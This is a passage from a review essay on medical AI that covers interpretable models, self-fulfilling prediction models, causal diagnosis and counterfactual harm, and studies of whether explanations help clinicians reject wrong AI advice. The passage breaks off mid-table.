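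Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data from the project with the interpretable method mentioned earlier, which adds up the effects of single variables and some pairs. On 14,199 patients, it was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843). It found the asthma pattern again and also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower-risk, which nobody had noticed in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspect these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

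An expert can delete the asthma term from such a model or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it would, other things being equal, give asthma patients roughly the average risk, about 11% in these data. In the invented example, that estimate would be high enough to keep most of them in hospital but still far below their true risk of 20%, a figure that has to come from outside the records.

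The model also rated patients as lower-risk if nobody had measured the urea in their blood, probably because doctors skip this test for people who look healthy. A missing test is a useful clue only while doctors choose whom to test, so the clue would disappear in a fully automated service that tested everyone.

Caruana and colleagues stress that a readable model is still based on correlations. Reading the model let people notice the asthma rule, but they needed to know how hospitals treat asthma to see why the rule was dangerous.

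### Predictions that make themselves come true

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that once a hospital starts acting on a model, the model's accuracy can rise while patients do worse.

In one example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because it can relieve symptoms but has side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict who will live another six months and treats only the patients with the best prospects. This excludes patients with fast-growing tumours, who tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

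To see what happens to the model's accuracy, suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy changes the outcome only for those with fast-growing ones.

| | Before: everyone has radiotherapy | After: only slow-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| All survivors | 100 | 80 |
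| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die within six months, and the model looks better because the two groups now differ more. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after a hospital starts using it to decide treatment. In their simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even when treatment effects were not extreme, and the AUC of some rose by more than 0.1.

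Conversely, a model's AUC can fall because the model helps patients. Suppose 100 people have a 30% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 10% risk. A model identifies the high-risk group, and a drug cuts their risk to 12%. Expected heart attacks fall from 40 to 22, but the model's AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.53 because the two groups now have nearly the same risk. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was preventing heart attacks.

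Another common check is calibration, which compares predicted risks with how often the outcome occurs. It would reveal a problem in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive but only 20% do. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers check calibration much less often than AUC. They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference. Perfect calibration after launch therefore suggests that a model meant to improve outcomes has not done so.

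The proofs assume a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, so they don't show how common the problem is. Even external validation cannot rule the problem out, so van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns some clinicians to use the model. For a fully automated system, researchers could randomly assign clinics instead.

### When a forecast is enough

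Some decisions need only an accurate prediction. Nigam Shah's example is a model that predicts a patient will die within 24 hours. He told Stanford HAI that by then it is too late for treatment to help, and the staff should call the family. Even a correct explanation of what is causing the death wouldn't change that decision.

A prediction of death is enough to decide whether to call the family. The reason for calling depends only on whether death is near, and the call doesn't affect whether the patient dies, so the forecast is just as accurate afterward. Much of diagnosis is similar. Referring someone to an eye specialist doesn't change whether their retina is already damaged, so a hospital can keep checking a screening program's accuracy in the usual way.

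The same mortality forecast would be dangerous if doctors used it to decide when to stop treatment. Suppose it predicts that ten patients will die, but one of them would survive with continued treatment. If doctors withdraw life support from all ten, that patient dies too. The forecast then appears to have been right every time, so people trying to improve it can't see the mistake. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in patients in a coma.

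A model's predictions can affect whole groups of patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that has a scarce machine for adding oxygen to the blood outside the body, and offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a lower chance for people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Without the machine, even fewer of them survive. If the technology later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer uses the machine on these patients.

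Retraining the model on new records could make matters worse, since the records would include the results of its own predictions. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This works only if some patients still receive treatment despite a poor forecast, and under full automation there might be no such patients. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) explores asking experts to judge how patients would have fared under different care. These judgements can fill gaps in the data, but nobody can check them against what would have happened.

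### Knowing what a treatment does and explaining one result

A treatment decision can depend on causal knowledge without anyone needing a causal explanation of each result. What the decision needs is an estimate of what the treatment does. Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, set out why this estimate is nearly always an average. The effect of a treatment on patient i is

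τ_i = Y_i(1) − Y_i(0),

the difference between the patient's outcome with treatment and without it. Nobody can observe both. But if researchers assign treatment at random, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates the average of τ_i.

Suppose trials show that a statin cuts the risk of a heart attack or stroke by a quarter for people like the 58-year-old man, whose risk is 8%. If 100 such men take it, six will have a heart attack or stroke instead of eight. That is a good reason to prescribe the statin, even though no one can say which two men will benefit. It would be just as good a reason if a black box had produced the 8% figure, provided the figure was accurate.

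An explanation of a single result can also be accurate and still be a bad guide to treatment. Suppose the pneumonia software displays the message, "This patient's risk is low partly because she has asthma. Without asthma, her score would be higher." Both sentences correctly describe the model's output. But a doctor who takes them to mean that asthma lowers the patient's actual risk may send her home, where she could die.

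This ambiguity affects many so-called counterfactual explanations. Mattioli and Pelillo praise a pneumonia detector that shows how a patient's X-ray would have to change for the model to reach a different diagnosis. This is probably more informative than a heat map, as they say, but it explains the model's output, not the patient's illness. By their own stricter standard, an explanation meant to guide treatment should reflect what would happen if someone intervened. The asthma explanation fails that standard even though it is perfectly faithful to the model.

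A randomised trial of the pneumonia software could in principle have exposed the danger without any explanation. But suppose the software decides on admission for 1,000 patients and doctors for another 1,000, and 5% of each group have asthma. In the invented example, about ten of the 50 asthma patients in the software's group would die, compared with two or three in the doctors' group. With around 110 deaths in each group overall, chance alone would often produce a larger difference. The researchers would probably miss the harm unless they looked at asthma patients separately, and even then would find it only after several people had died. If they read the model before the trial, they would know which patients to worry about.

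### Diagnosis as a question about causes

Diagnosis may itself need causal reasoning when a patient's symptoms have several possible causes. *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2020) gives the example of an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. He may well have emphysema, a lung disease common among smokers, but it is unlikely to be causing these symptoms. Angina, pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart, is a better diagnosis.

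Most diagnostic programs rank diseases by how probable they are given the evidence. Richens and colleagues instead asked how many of the patient's symptoms would disappear if a doctor could cure the disease. They call this the expected disablement:

E(D) = Σ_s P(s absent | evidence, do(D cured)),

where the sum runs over the symptoms the patient has. Suppose the smoker has a 70% chance of emphysema and a 40% chance of angina. A ranking by probability puts emphysema first. But if curing emphysema would remove an average of 0.1 symptoms and curing angina would remove 0.8, the causal ranking puts angina first.

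The calculation requires a causal model of disease. Richens and colleagues used a network of hundreds of diseases, symptoms and risk factors, with probabilities drawn from population data and doctors' judgement. Data alone cannot supply the network's assumptions that each disease a patient has may independently trigger a symptom and that no disease ever suppresses one.

The test used 1,671 cases written by one group of doctors and compared the two rankings with the diagnoses of 44 other doctors. Each doctor listed as many possible diseases as they thought fit for a case, and the programs gave lists of the same length. The doctors included the right disease 71.4% of the time, the ordinary ranking 72.5% and the causal ranking 77.3%. Both programs used the same disease network, so the improvement came entirely from the different way of ranking diseases. The causal ranking placed the right disease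 higher than the ordinary ranking did in 24.7% of cases and lower in 1.9%, and it helped most with rare diseases.

When the programs could name only one disease, the gain in accuracy was just 2.5%. The test also favoured the causal method somewhat, because the writer of each case started from a disease and listed the symptoms it would cause. Real patients often have several illnesses at once and may describe them badly. Richens, Lee and Johri (2021) later released their data and code in *Author Correction* and disclosed that they all worked for Babylon Health, a company that made diagnostic software.

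The result matters for full automation because the program used causal knowledge without anyone reading an explanation. Software can reason about causes internally, and testers can measure whether this reasoning makes it more accurate.

### Should software avoid harming individual patients?

Two treatments can have the same average effect and still seem morally different. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a hypothetical disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but the second kills some patients, 10% of the total, who would have recovered without it. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer the first.

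They define the harm of a treatment as how much worse off a patient is than they would have been under some default, such as no treatment, and count it as zero for patients who are better off. Software can then choose the treatment with the highest value of

benefit to the patient − λ × harm,

where "benefit" is the usual expected outcome and λ sets how much extra weight to give to harm. They applied this to trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. With λ at 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. They also found that a dose below the usual optimum could reduce expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the drug's effect. "Harm" here means that a patient's psychiatric symptoms end up worse than they would have been without the drug, so these figures don't include side effects.

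Trials cannot measure this kind of harm directly. In a trial of either imaginary treatment, 50% of patients would survive without it and 80% with it. Given those figures, the treatment could be killing anywhere from 0% to 20% of all patients who receive it, counting only those who would have lived without it. Getting a single number requires further assumptions about how the treatment works.

Some statisticians reject the whole approach. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call a similar proposal by Pearl and his collaborators "dangerously misguided", and argue that doctors should choose treatments by their expected outcomes. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) points out that when the outcome is death, policies based on counterfactual harm will generally lead to more deaths. Suppose a new treatment saves 85% of patients but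 kills another 7% who would have recovered without it. Software that gives harm enough extra weight will choose an older treatment that saves 80% and kills nobody, so five more people in every 100 will die.

Ranking treatments by counterfactual harm can also produce a cycle. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives a constructed example with tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics are at least as likely to help a patient as to harm them compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics are at least as likely to help as to harm compared with strong ones. But at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. Software that always switched to the treatment favoured in the next comparison could keep switching forever. Ranking treatments by expected outcome avoids this, and randomised trials provide the information needed to do so.

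Pearl and Scott Mueller argued that only counterfactual analysis could detect some harmful treatments. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) replies that their example gave the counterfactual analysis more information than the method it was compared with. It argues that, under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, the two methods always agree on whether a treatment is harmful if they use the same information.

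The critics make the stronger argument about how automated software should choose between treatments, particularly when lives are at stake. But finding out why patients die is still worthwhile. If the second imaginary treatment kills people through a liver reaction, researchers may be able to develop a blood test that predicts the reaction and give patients at risk a different treatment. More people would then survive, and a trial could confirm this.

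### Automated prescribing and dose adjustment

As with statins, an automated prescriber needs little causal knowledge of its own when others have already established what its drugs do. The acne app in Utah mainly has to identify patients its treatments suit, and software that adjusts doses within a clinician's plan relies on the causal knowledge the clinician put into it.

Software that learns doses from past records is much riskier. Suppose doctors give a low dose to patients with mild illness, 10% of whom get worse, and a high dose to patients with severe illness, 30% of whom get worse. In the records, patients on the high dose do worse, but if the software cut the dose for the severely ill, perhaps 50% of them would get worse. Developers can adjust for severity if doctors recorded it well, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impression that a patient looked ill. Before such a system acts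 alone, its developers should have trial evidence about the doses or a convincing argument that the records contain everything that influenced doctors' choices.

Dose adjustment is also ongoing, so each change affects the readings the software uses to recommend the next one. After a few months, the hospital may no longer have comparable patients who followed the old approach. It could preserve a comparison by introducing the software at randomly chosen clinics first. Where two doses seem equally good, it could also ask patients to agree to a random choice between them, so that the software's later recommendations are based on evidence of the doses' effects.

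## Do explanations help clinicians rely on AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong?

Most medical AI advises a clinician, who is supposed to notice when the advice is wrong. Developers often add explanations to help her do this. If the pneumonia software lists asthma as a reason for a low risk, for instance, she may realise that she shouldn't send the patient home. Researchers have tested this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong, with and without an explanation. The explanations often made people more willing to accept advice, but seldom made them much better at rejecting bad advice.

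### Trust and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. A doctor may distrust a program but follow its advice because she has no time to check it, or trust the program and still ignore its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats trust and reliance as related but distinct, and measures reliance partly by how often people use a system's predictions.

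When an AI system is wrong about a patient, the patient is safer with a doctor who doubts it, yet many studies measure only whether explanations increase trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024) reviews seven studies of medical imaging, four of which linked explanations to greater trust. That finding doesn't show whether the doctors should have trusted those systems. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, recommend that researchers aim for "appropriate trust", so that clinicians accept an AI's advice only when trust in it is justified.

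Appropriate reliance means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues proposed measuring these separately. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, apply their measures to doctors who answer a question before and after seeing an AI's answer:

- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which she switches to the AI's answer.
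- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which she keeps her own answer.

Ideally, AI reliance and self-reliance would both be 100%, but anything that makes a doctor trust the AI more is likely to raise the first and lower the second. Suppose a doctor and a program disagree about 90 patients, and the program is right in 60 cases and the doctor in the other 30.

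| How the doctor responds | Her mistakes corrected (of 60) | Her right answers abandoned (of 30) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the program | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows it selectively | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Follows it more readily after seeing explanations | 48 | 18 | 30 |
| Always follows it | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Follows it only when it is right | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Here the explanations make the doctor accept more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, and her accuracy stays the same. Researchers who measured only trust would count this as a success.

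A doctor who always follows the program gets the same results as full automation. Reviewing the program's advice improves accuracy only if the doctor correctly rejects bad advice more often than she wrongly rejects good advice. The selective doctor in the table does each 20 times, so her patients would do just as well, on average, if the program acted alone.

### Automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it among clinicians who used decision support. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, where she fails to act because the system didn't prompt her. A radiologist makes the first kind of error if she diagnoses a tumour because the software flagged a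 harmless shadow, and the second if she overlooks a tumour because the software flagged nothing.

Wrong AI suggestions can make radiologists much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

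These figures don't show how often automation bias harms patients. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, and few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong 30% of the time. But a better system might make doctors less careful, because they would go weeks without seeing a mistake.

### Heat maps of a biased model

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) report the best-known test of whether explanations protect clinicians from bad advice. They asked clinicians in 13 American states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). All of them saw the AI's ratings, and half also saw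 heat maps of the chest X-rays.

Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The researchers also deliberately built biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

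The heat maps gave a useful clue by highlighting low bone density instead of the lungs. To use it, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted areas were bones, guess that the model was estimating age, and disregard its rating. She might also hesitate because an 80-year-old with breathing trouble may well have pneumonia, even if the model's rating is based on age.

The Michigan result also matters for regulation, because the FDA had encouraged developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians could review it. But the study tested only one kind of explanation, and it used an online survey. The clinicians might have taken more care with their own patients.

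Other research suggests that the form of an explanation affects how readily doctors accept advice. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations that pointed to part of a chest X-ray with more general ones. According to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*, the study included 220 doctors, 132 of them radiologists, and the general explanations used similar images from earlier examinations. The doctors placed more "simple trust" in explanations that pointed to part of the image, whether or not the advice was correct. Their ratings of the AI's usefulness showed no effect of explanation type, so asking doctors which explanations help them may not identify the ones that do.

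An explanation can mislead even if everything in it is true. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that explanations improved people's performance when the explanation and the advice were both right or both wrong, but that correct explanations led people to agree with wrong advice. For example, a program might correctly identify fluid in the lungs but attribute it to pneumonia when the cause was heart failure. A doctor who checked the explanation would find the fluid and feel reassured.

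### Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

Heat maps are crude, so better explanations might help clinicians more. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that explains its diagnoses in terms dermatologists already use. It looks for recognised features of melanoma, such as black dots near the edge of a mole, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It then names the features and outlines them on the image. The features it identified overlapped with those identified by clinicians about as much as the clinicians' overlapped with each other's.

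The researchers tested it in three phases, with 116 clinicians in the last two. The clinicians' accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless moles, was 66.2% without AI and 72.3% when they saw the system's diagnoses. Adding the explanations raised it to 73.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses rose by 12.25%, and their trust in the system by 17.52%.

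When the system was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. This difference could also be chance (the confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9), so the study doesn't show that the explanations made automation bias worse. But people can become considerably more trusting without becoming much more accurate, as the study shows. Clinicians should have been more careful when the system reported that it was uncertain, but their trust was no lower in those cases.

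Chanda and colleagues present the increase in trust as a benefit, because dermatologists may be more willing to adopt a system they trust. This is reasonable if the system is more accurate than they are. It scored 81% on its own test images, so a dermatologist who followed it more often might improve in the long run. But the explanations would then help by persuading her to defer to the system, rather than by helping her find its mistakes.

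A later study with the same kind of explanation was more encouraging. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images. The dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with explanations than with AI without explanations, a statistically significant difference. By contrast, in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

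Jackson and colleagues' review suggests that such mixed results are typical. Of 13 studies that tested how explanations affected clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse. This count ignores the size of each effect, and some of the studies that found no effect may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, clinicians trusted the AI less after seeing its explanations for wrong advice, which is the intended effect. Only two of the 45 studies in the review took place in real clinics.

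### A simple model with nothing hidden

Rudin's preferred remedy for unreliable explanations is an interpretable model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether such a model helps people catch errors. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model started from a fixed figure and added or subtracted amounts for features such as floor area. Some people saw these amounts, while others used the same model but saw only its prediction.

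People who saw a simple version with two features became better at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight features. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the people using it.

The researchers then showed them an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and didn't account for the shortage of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see how the model worked corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

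The extra numbers probably distracted people from the apartment itself. In a later experiment, the researchers added a note that the combination of rooms was unusual, and the harm from transparency essentially disappeared. People who could see the model's workings also corrected it better when they had to estimate the price before seeing the model.

The result may not fully apply to doctors, who would probably notice a strange combination of symptoms more easily than most people notice that an apartment has too many bathrooms. Still, the experiment makes it harder to blame the poor results with heat maps on inaccurate explanations alone. Its explanation matched the model exactly, and users understood it well enough to predict the model's output, yet it made them worse at catching a large error. Caruana's team found the asthma rule by reading a model carefully before anyone used it, whereas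 a doctor who sees the same model with each new patient has a different task and much less time.

### Language models that give reasons

Language models can explain a diagnosis in ordinary prose, which should be easier to check than a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases. Some worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

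The step-by-step reasoning worked best. Radiologists who saw it were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little or no explanation (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses did not do significantly better than those without AI. This is some of the best evidence that written reasons can help doctors.

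Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their view that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw little or no explanation followed it 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the brief text that came with the diagnosis was correct. The reasoning therefore made radiologists no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses than little or no explanation did. They did much worse with the list, following its first suggestion at least 63% of the time when it was wrong.

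Part of the benefit came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave its usual answer. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning after adjusting for this difference, but found no significant effect when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. That restriction excludes many of the cases where the AI's help made the most difference, so the result doesn't rule out a real benefit.

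Doctors may also accept flawed explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that Umerenkov and colleagues found that doctors were more likely to agree with a diagnosis when a language model had explained it, even though the explanations contained many errors.

Citations let a doctor compare the AI's answer with its source, which might make them safer. Chanda and colleagues tested this in 2026 with CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and displays passages from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 exam-style questions, then saw CORA's answer and its sources. They judged whether each passage supported the answer before deciding whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

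The citations improved safety when CORA was right and reduced it when CORA was wrong. When doctors were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34.0% of the time if they didn't. When doctors were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 34.8% of the time if they thought a citation supported CORA's, and 92.0% of the time if they didn't.

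The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't assign the supportive citations at random. The doctors also rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. But the gap is too large to be due to chance alone, and it counts against the idea that traceable sources let doctors check what an AI writes. These doctors had the sources with the relevant sentences highlighted, and they had to judge each passage. A busy doctor in a clinic would probably check less. Chanda and colleagues suspect that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like support without containing the evidence that settles the question.

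### Warnings instead of reasons

The note about unusual apartments worked even though it only told people where to be careful and explained nothing about the model. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a similar approach with 72 doctors who had training in AI. They worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of these recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a medical benchmark, and a rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of assessments by three other language models.

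Doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped. It also didn't compare the warnings with explanations. But the gain is at least as large as the one Spitzer and colleagues found when doctors saw step-by-step reasoning instead of a bare diagnosis, and a traffic light is quick to read.

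A warning light can also mislead, because if all the models make the same mistake, it will be green when it should be red. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which showing doctors how certain the AI was improved their diagnoses overall, but made them worse when the AI was highly certain. A hospital would need to test how often a green light accompanies a serious error, just as it would test the diagnostic system itself.

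Doctors could also reach their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Judging first seems to have helped people correct the apartment model, but it may also make doctors resist good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions helped doctors much less once they had already formed a hypothesis.

### Should clinicians see explanations at all?

In 2021, Boris Babic and colleagues argued in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that post hoc explanations give clinicians false assurance. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues made the same argument that year, writing of the "false hope" of current methods. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) cites both for the point that such explanations only approximate the black box, so a doctor has to decide whether to believe the explanation as well as the result.

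Ghassemi and colleagues also argue that explanations can help people judge how a model behaves in general, but not whether it is right about one patient. If a heat map highlights part of a mole, a dermatologist will look there and may find a sign of melanoma. She will naturally assume that the model found the same sign, although it may have responded to a ruler or a pen mark nearby. According to the melanoma paper by Chanda and colleagues, Ghassemi proposes thorough internal and external validation instead.

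The experiments give this argument considerable support. Clinicians failed to use heat maps that showed that a model was using the wrong part of the body, and CORA's doctors rarely kept a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. But people also follow wrong advice that comes without an explanation, so removing explanations wouldn't eliminate the problem.

*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* replies that Ghassemi's objection applies mainly to images, where a highlighted patch has no definite meaning. If a model based on health records lists a patient's glucose and body mass index as its main reasons, a doctor understands them and can judge whether they make sense. She can also report odd reasons to the developers, who might then find a fault that affects many patients. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, since 29 of the 45 studies in Jackson's review used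 images or video. However, users of the apartment model missed its most obvious mistake even though its features were clearly named.

The same paper argues that training is the answer to users' biases. It points out that many researchers misunderstand statistical significance, yet nobody takes this as a reason to abandon significance tests. But so far, training in AI has not protected doctors very well. The CORA paper cites a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model made doctors less accurate even though they had been trained in AI. Jackson and colleagues report that knowing more about AI either had no effect on clinicians' performance or made it worse. These are only a few studies, and training doctors to catch a particular system's known faults might work better than teaching them about AI in general.

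The paper's strongest reply is mainly about developers rather than doctors at the bedside, so the critics and defenders of explanations are partly arguing about different users. According to the paper, developers discard most models before testing them on patients because explanations show that the models are medically implausible. This is compatible with everything Ghassemi and Babic say about individual results, and it fits the evidence on shortcuts.

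Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard share the critics' doubts about post hoc explanations, but they argue that a blanket preference for accuracy can also be a "lethal prejudice", London's term for a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models. They argue this because patients benefit from a system only if doctors use it well. People often reject an algorithm after seeing it make a minor mistake, and they are more likely to do so if they find it opaque. Even if doctors are wrong to prefer models they understand, developers may have to accommodate that preference to get their systems used.

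Suppose a doctor working alone is right for 70% of patients, a black box for 90%, and an interpretable model for 85%. She follows the black box for 60% of patients and the interpretable model for 90%, and her choice doesn't depend on whether the advice is right. With the black box, she is right 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82% of the time. With the interpretable model, she is right 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 70% = 83.5% of the time, slightly more often even though the model is less accurate.

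The argument is valid, but it needs evidence that doctors follow interpretable models that much more often. In the apartment experiments, people followed the transparent model no more closely than the black box. In the melanoma study, explanations raised trust by 17.52% but agreement with the AI by only 2.4 percentage points. An effect that small would rarely justify choosing a less accurate model.

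This argument doesn't apply to full automation. In the example, the black box acting alone would be right 90% of the time and the interpretable model 85%. A hospital might still prefer the interpretable model because its developers can find faults in it more easily, but the hospital would need evidence that this was worth the lost accuracy.

### Does human review make a system safer?

If doctors who see explanations still miss the AI's errors, both the explanations and the doctors' review are weak safeguards. A hospital can't defend a system by saying that a doctor approves every result unless it has some evidence that doctors catch the wrong ones.

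In the CORA study, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors were right in 48 of these before seeing its answer, but in only 31 afterwards. Their review therefore caught about a third of CORA's errors, whereas a second group of doctors who never saw its answers would have been right in about half of these cases. The doctors in the study also had the advantage of answering first, which a doctor who approves prepared prescriptions may not have.

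Review can also lead to errors when the AI is right. The doctors rejected CORA's correct answer 61 times when their own was wrong, about twice as often as they rejected a wrong one. If they had accepted all of CORA's answers, they would have been right 87.5% of the time instead of 82.6%.

In other studies, language models have also done better alone than with a doctor in charge. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some doctors access to a language model and others only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors took part, and the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In Spitzer's experiment, GPT-4 alone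 was also more accurate than any group of radiologists. As models improve, a reviewer will have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to reject by mistake.

These results don't show that any of the models is ready to act alone. All three studies used written cases that somebody had already selected and summarised. A real patient may leave out an important symptom or have a problem that no multiple-choice question covers, and a doctor may notice this when the software misses it. The comparison also gives all mistakes equal weight. A doctor's review is well worth having if the errors she catches would have killed people and the good advice she rejects would only have cleared up a rash sooner.

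Reviewers do not always defer to the AI. DERM's reviewers reversed many of its discharges, perhaps because keeping a patient on the cancer pathway carried little risk for them, whereas missing a melanoma would have been serious. The consequences reviewers face for mistakes may therefore affect how well review works as much as the explanations they see.

A hospital can measure this for its own staff. It could slip old cases with known errors into the reviewers' queue, as the researchers did in the ChatGPT trial, and count how many they catch with and without explanations. It could also have some reviewers judge a sample of cases before seeing the software's result. If these reviewers catch far more errors, the hospital would do better to pay for independent second readings of the riskiest cases than to have a doctor approve every result.

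## How can the quality of an explanation be judged?

The experiments with clinicians measured explanations by their effect on decisions, but explanations have other uses. A developer looking for a fault needs an accurate description of what the model did (fidelity). A researcher studying a disease needs an explanation that is true of patients. An explanation can have one of these qualities and lack the others, so each needs its own test.

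Suppose a model flags pneumonia on an X-ray only because it recognises a metal marker that one hospital uses. The patient does have pneumonia, in the lower right lung. The software could give the doctor any of these explanations:

| Explanation | Faithful to the model? | True of the disease? | Does the doctor understand it and use it well? |
|---|---|---|---|
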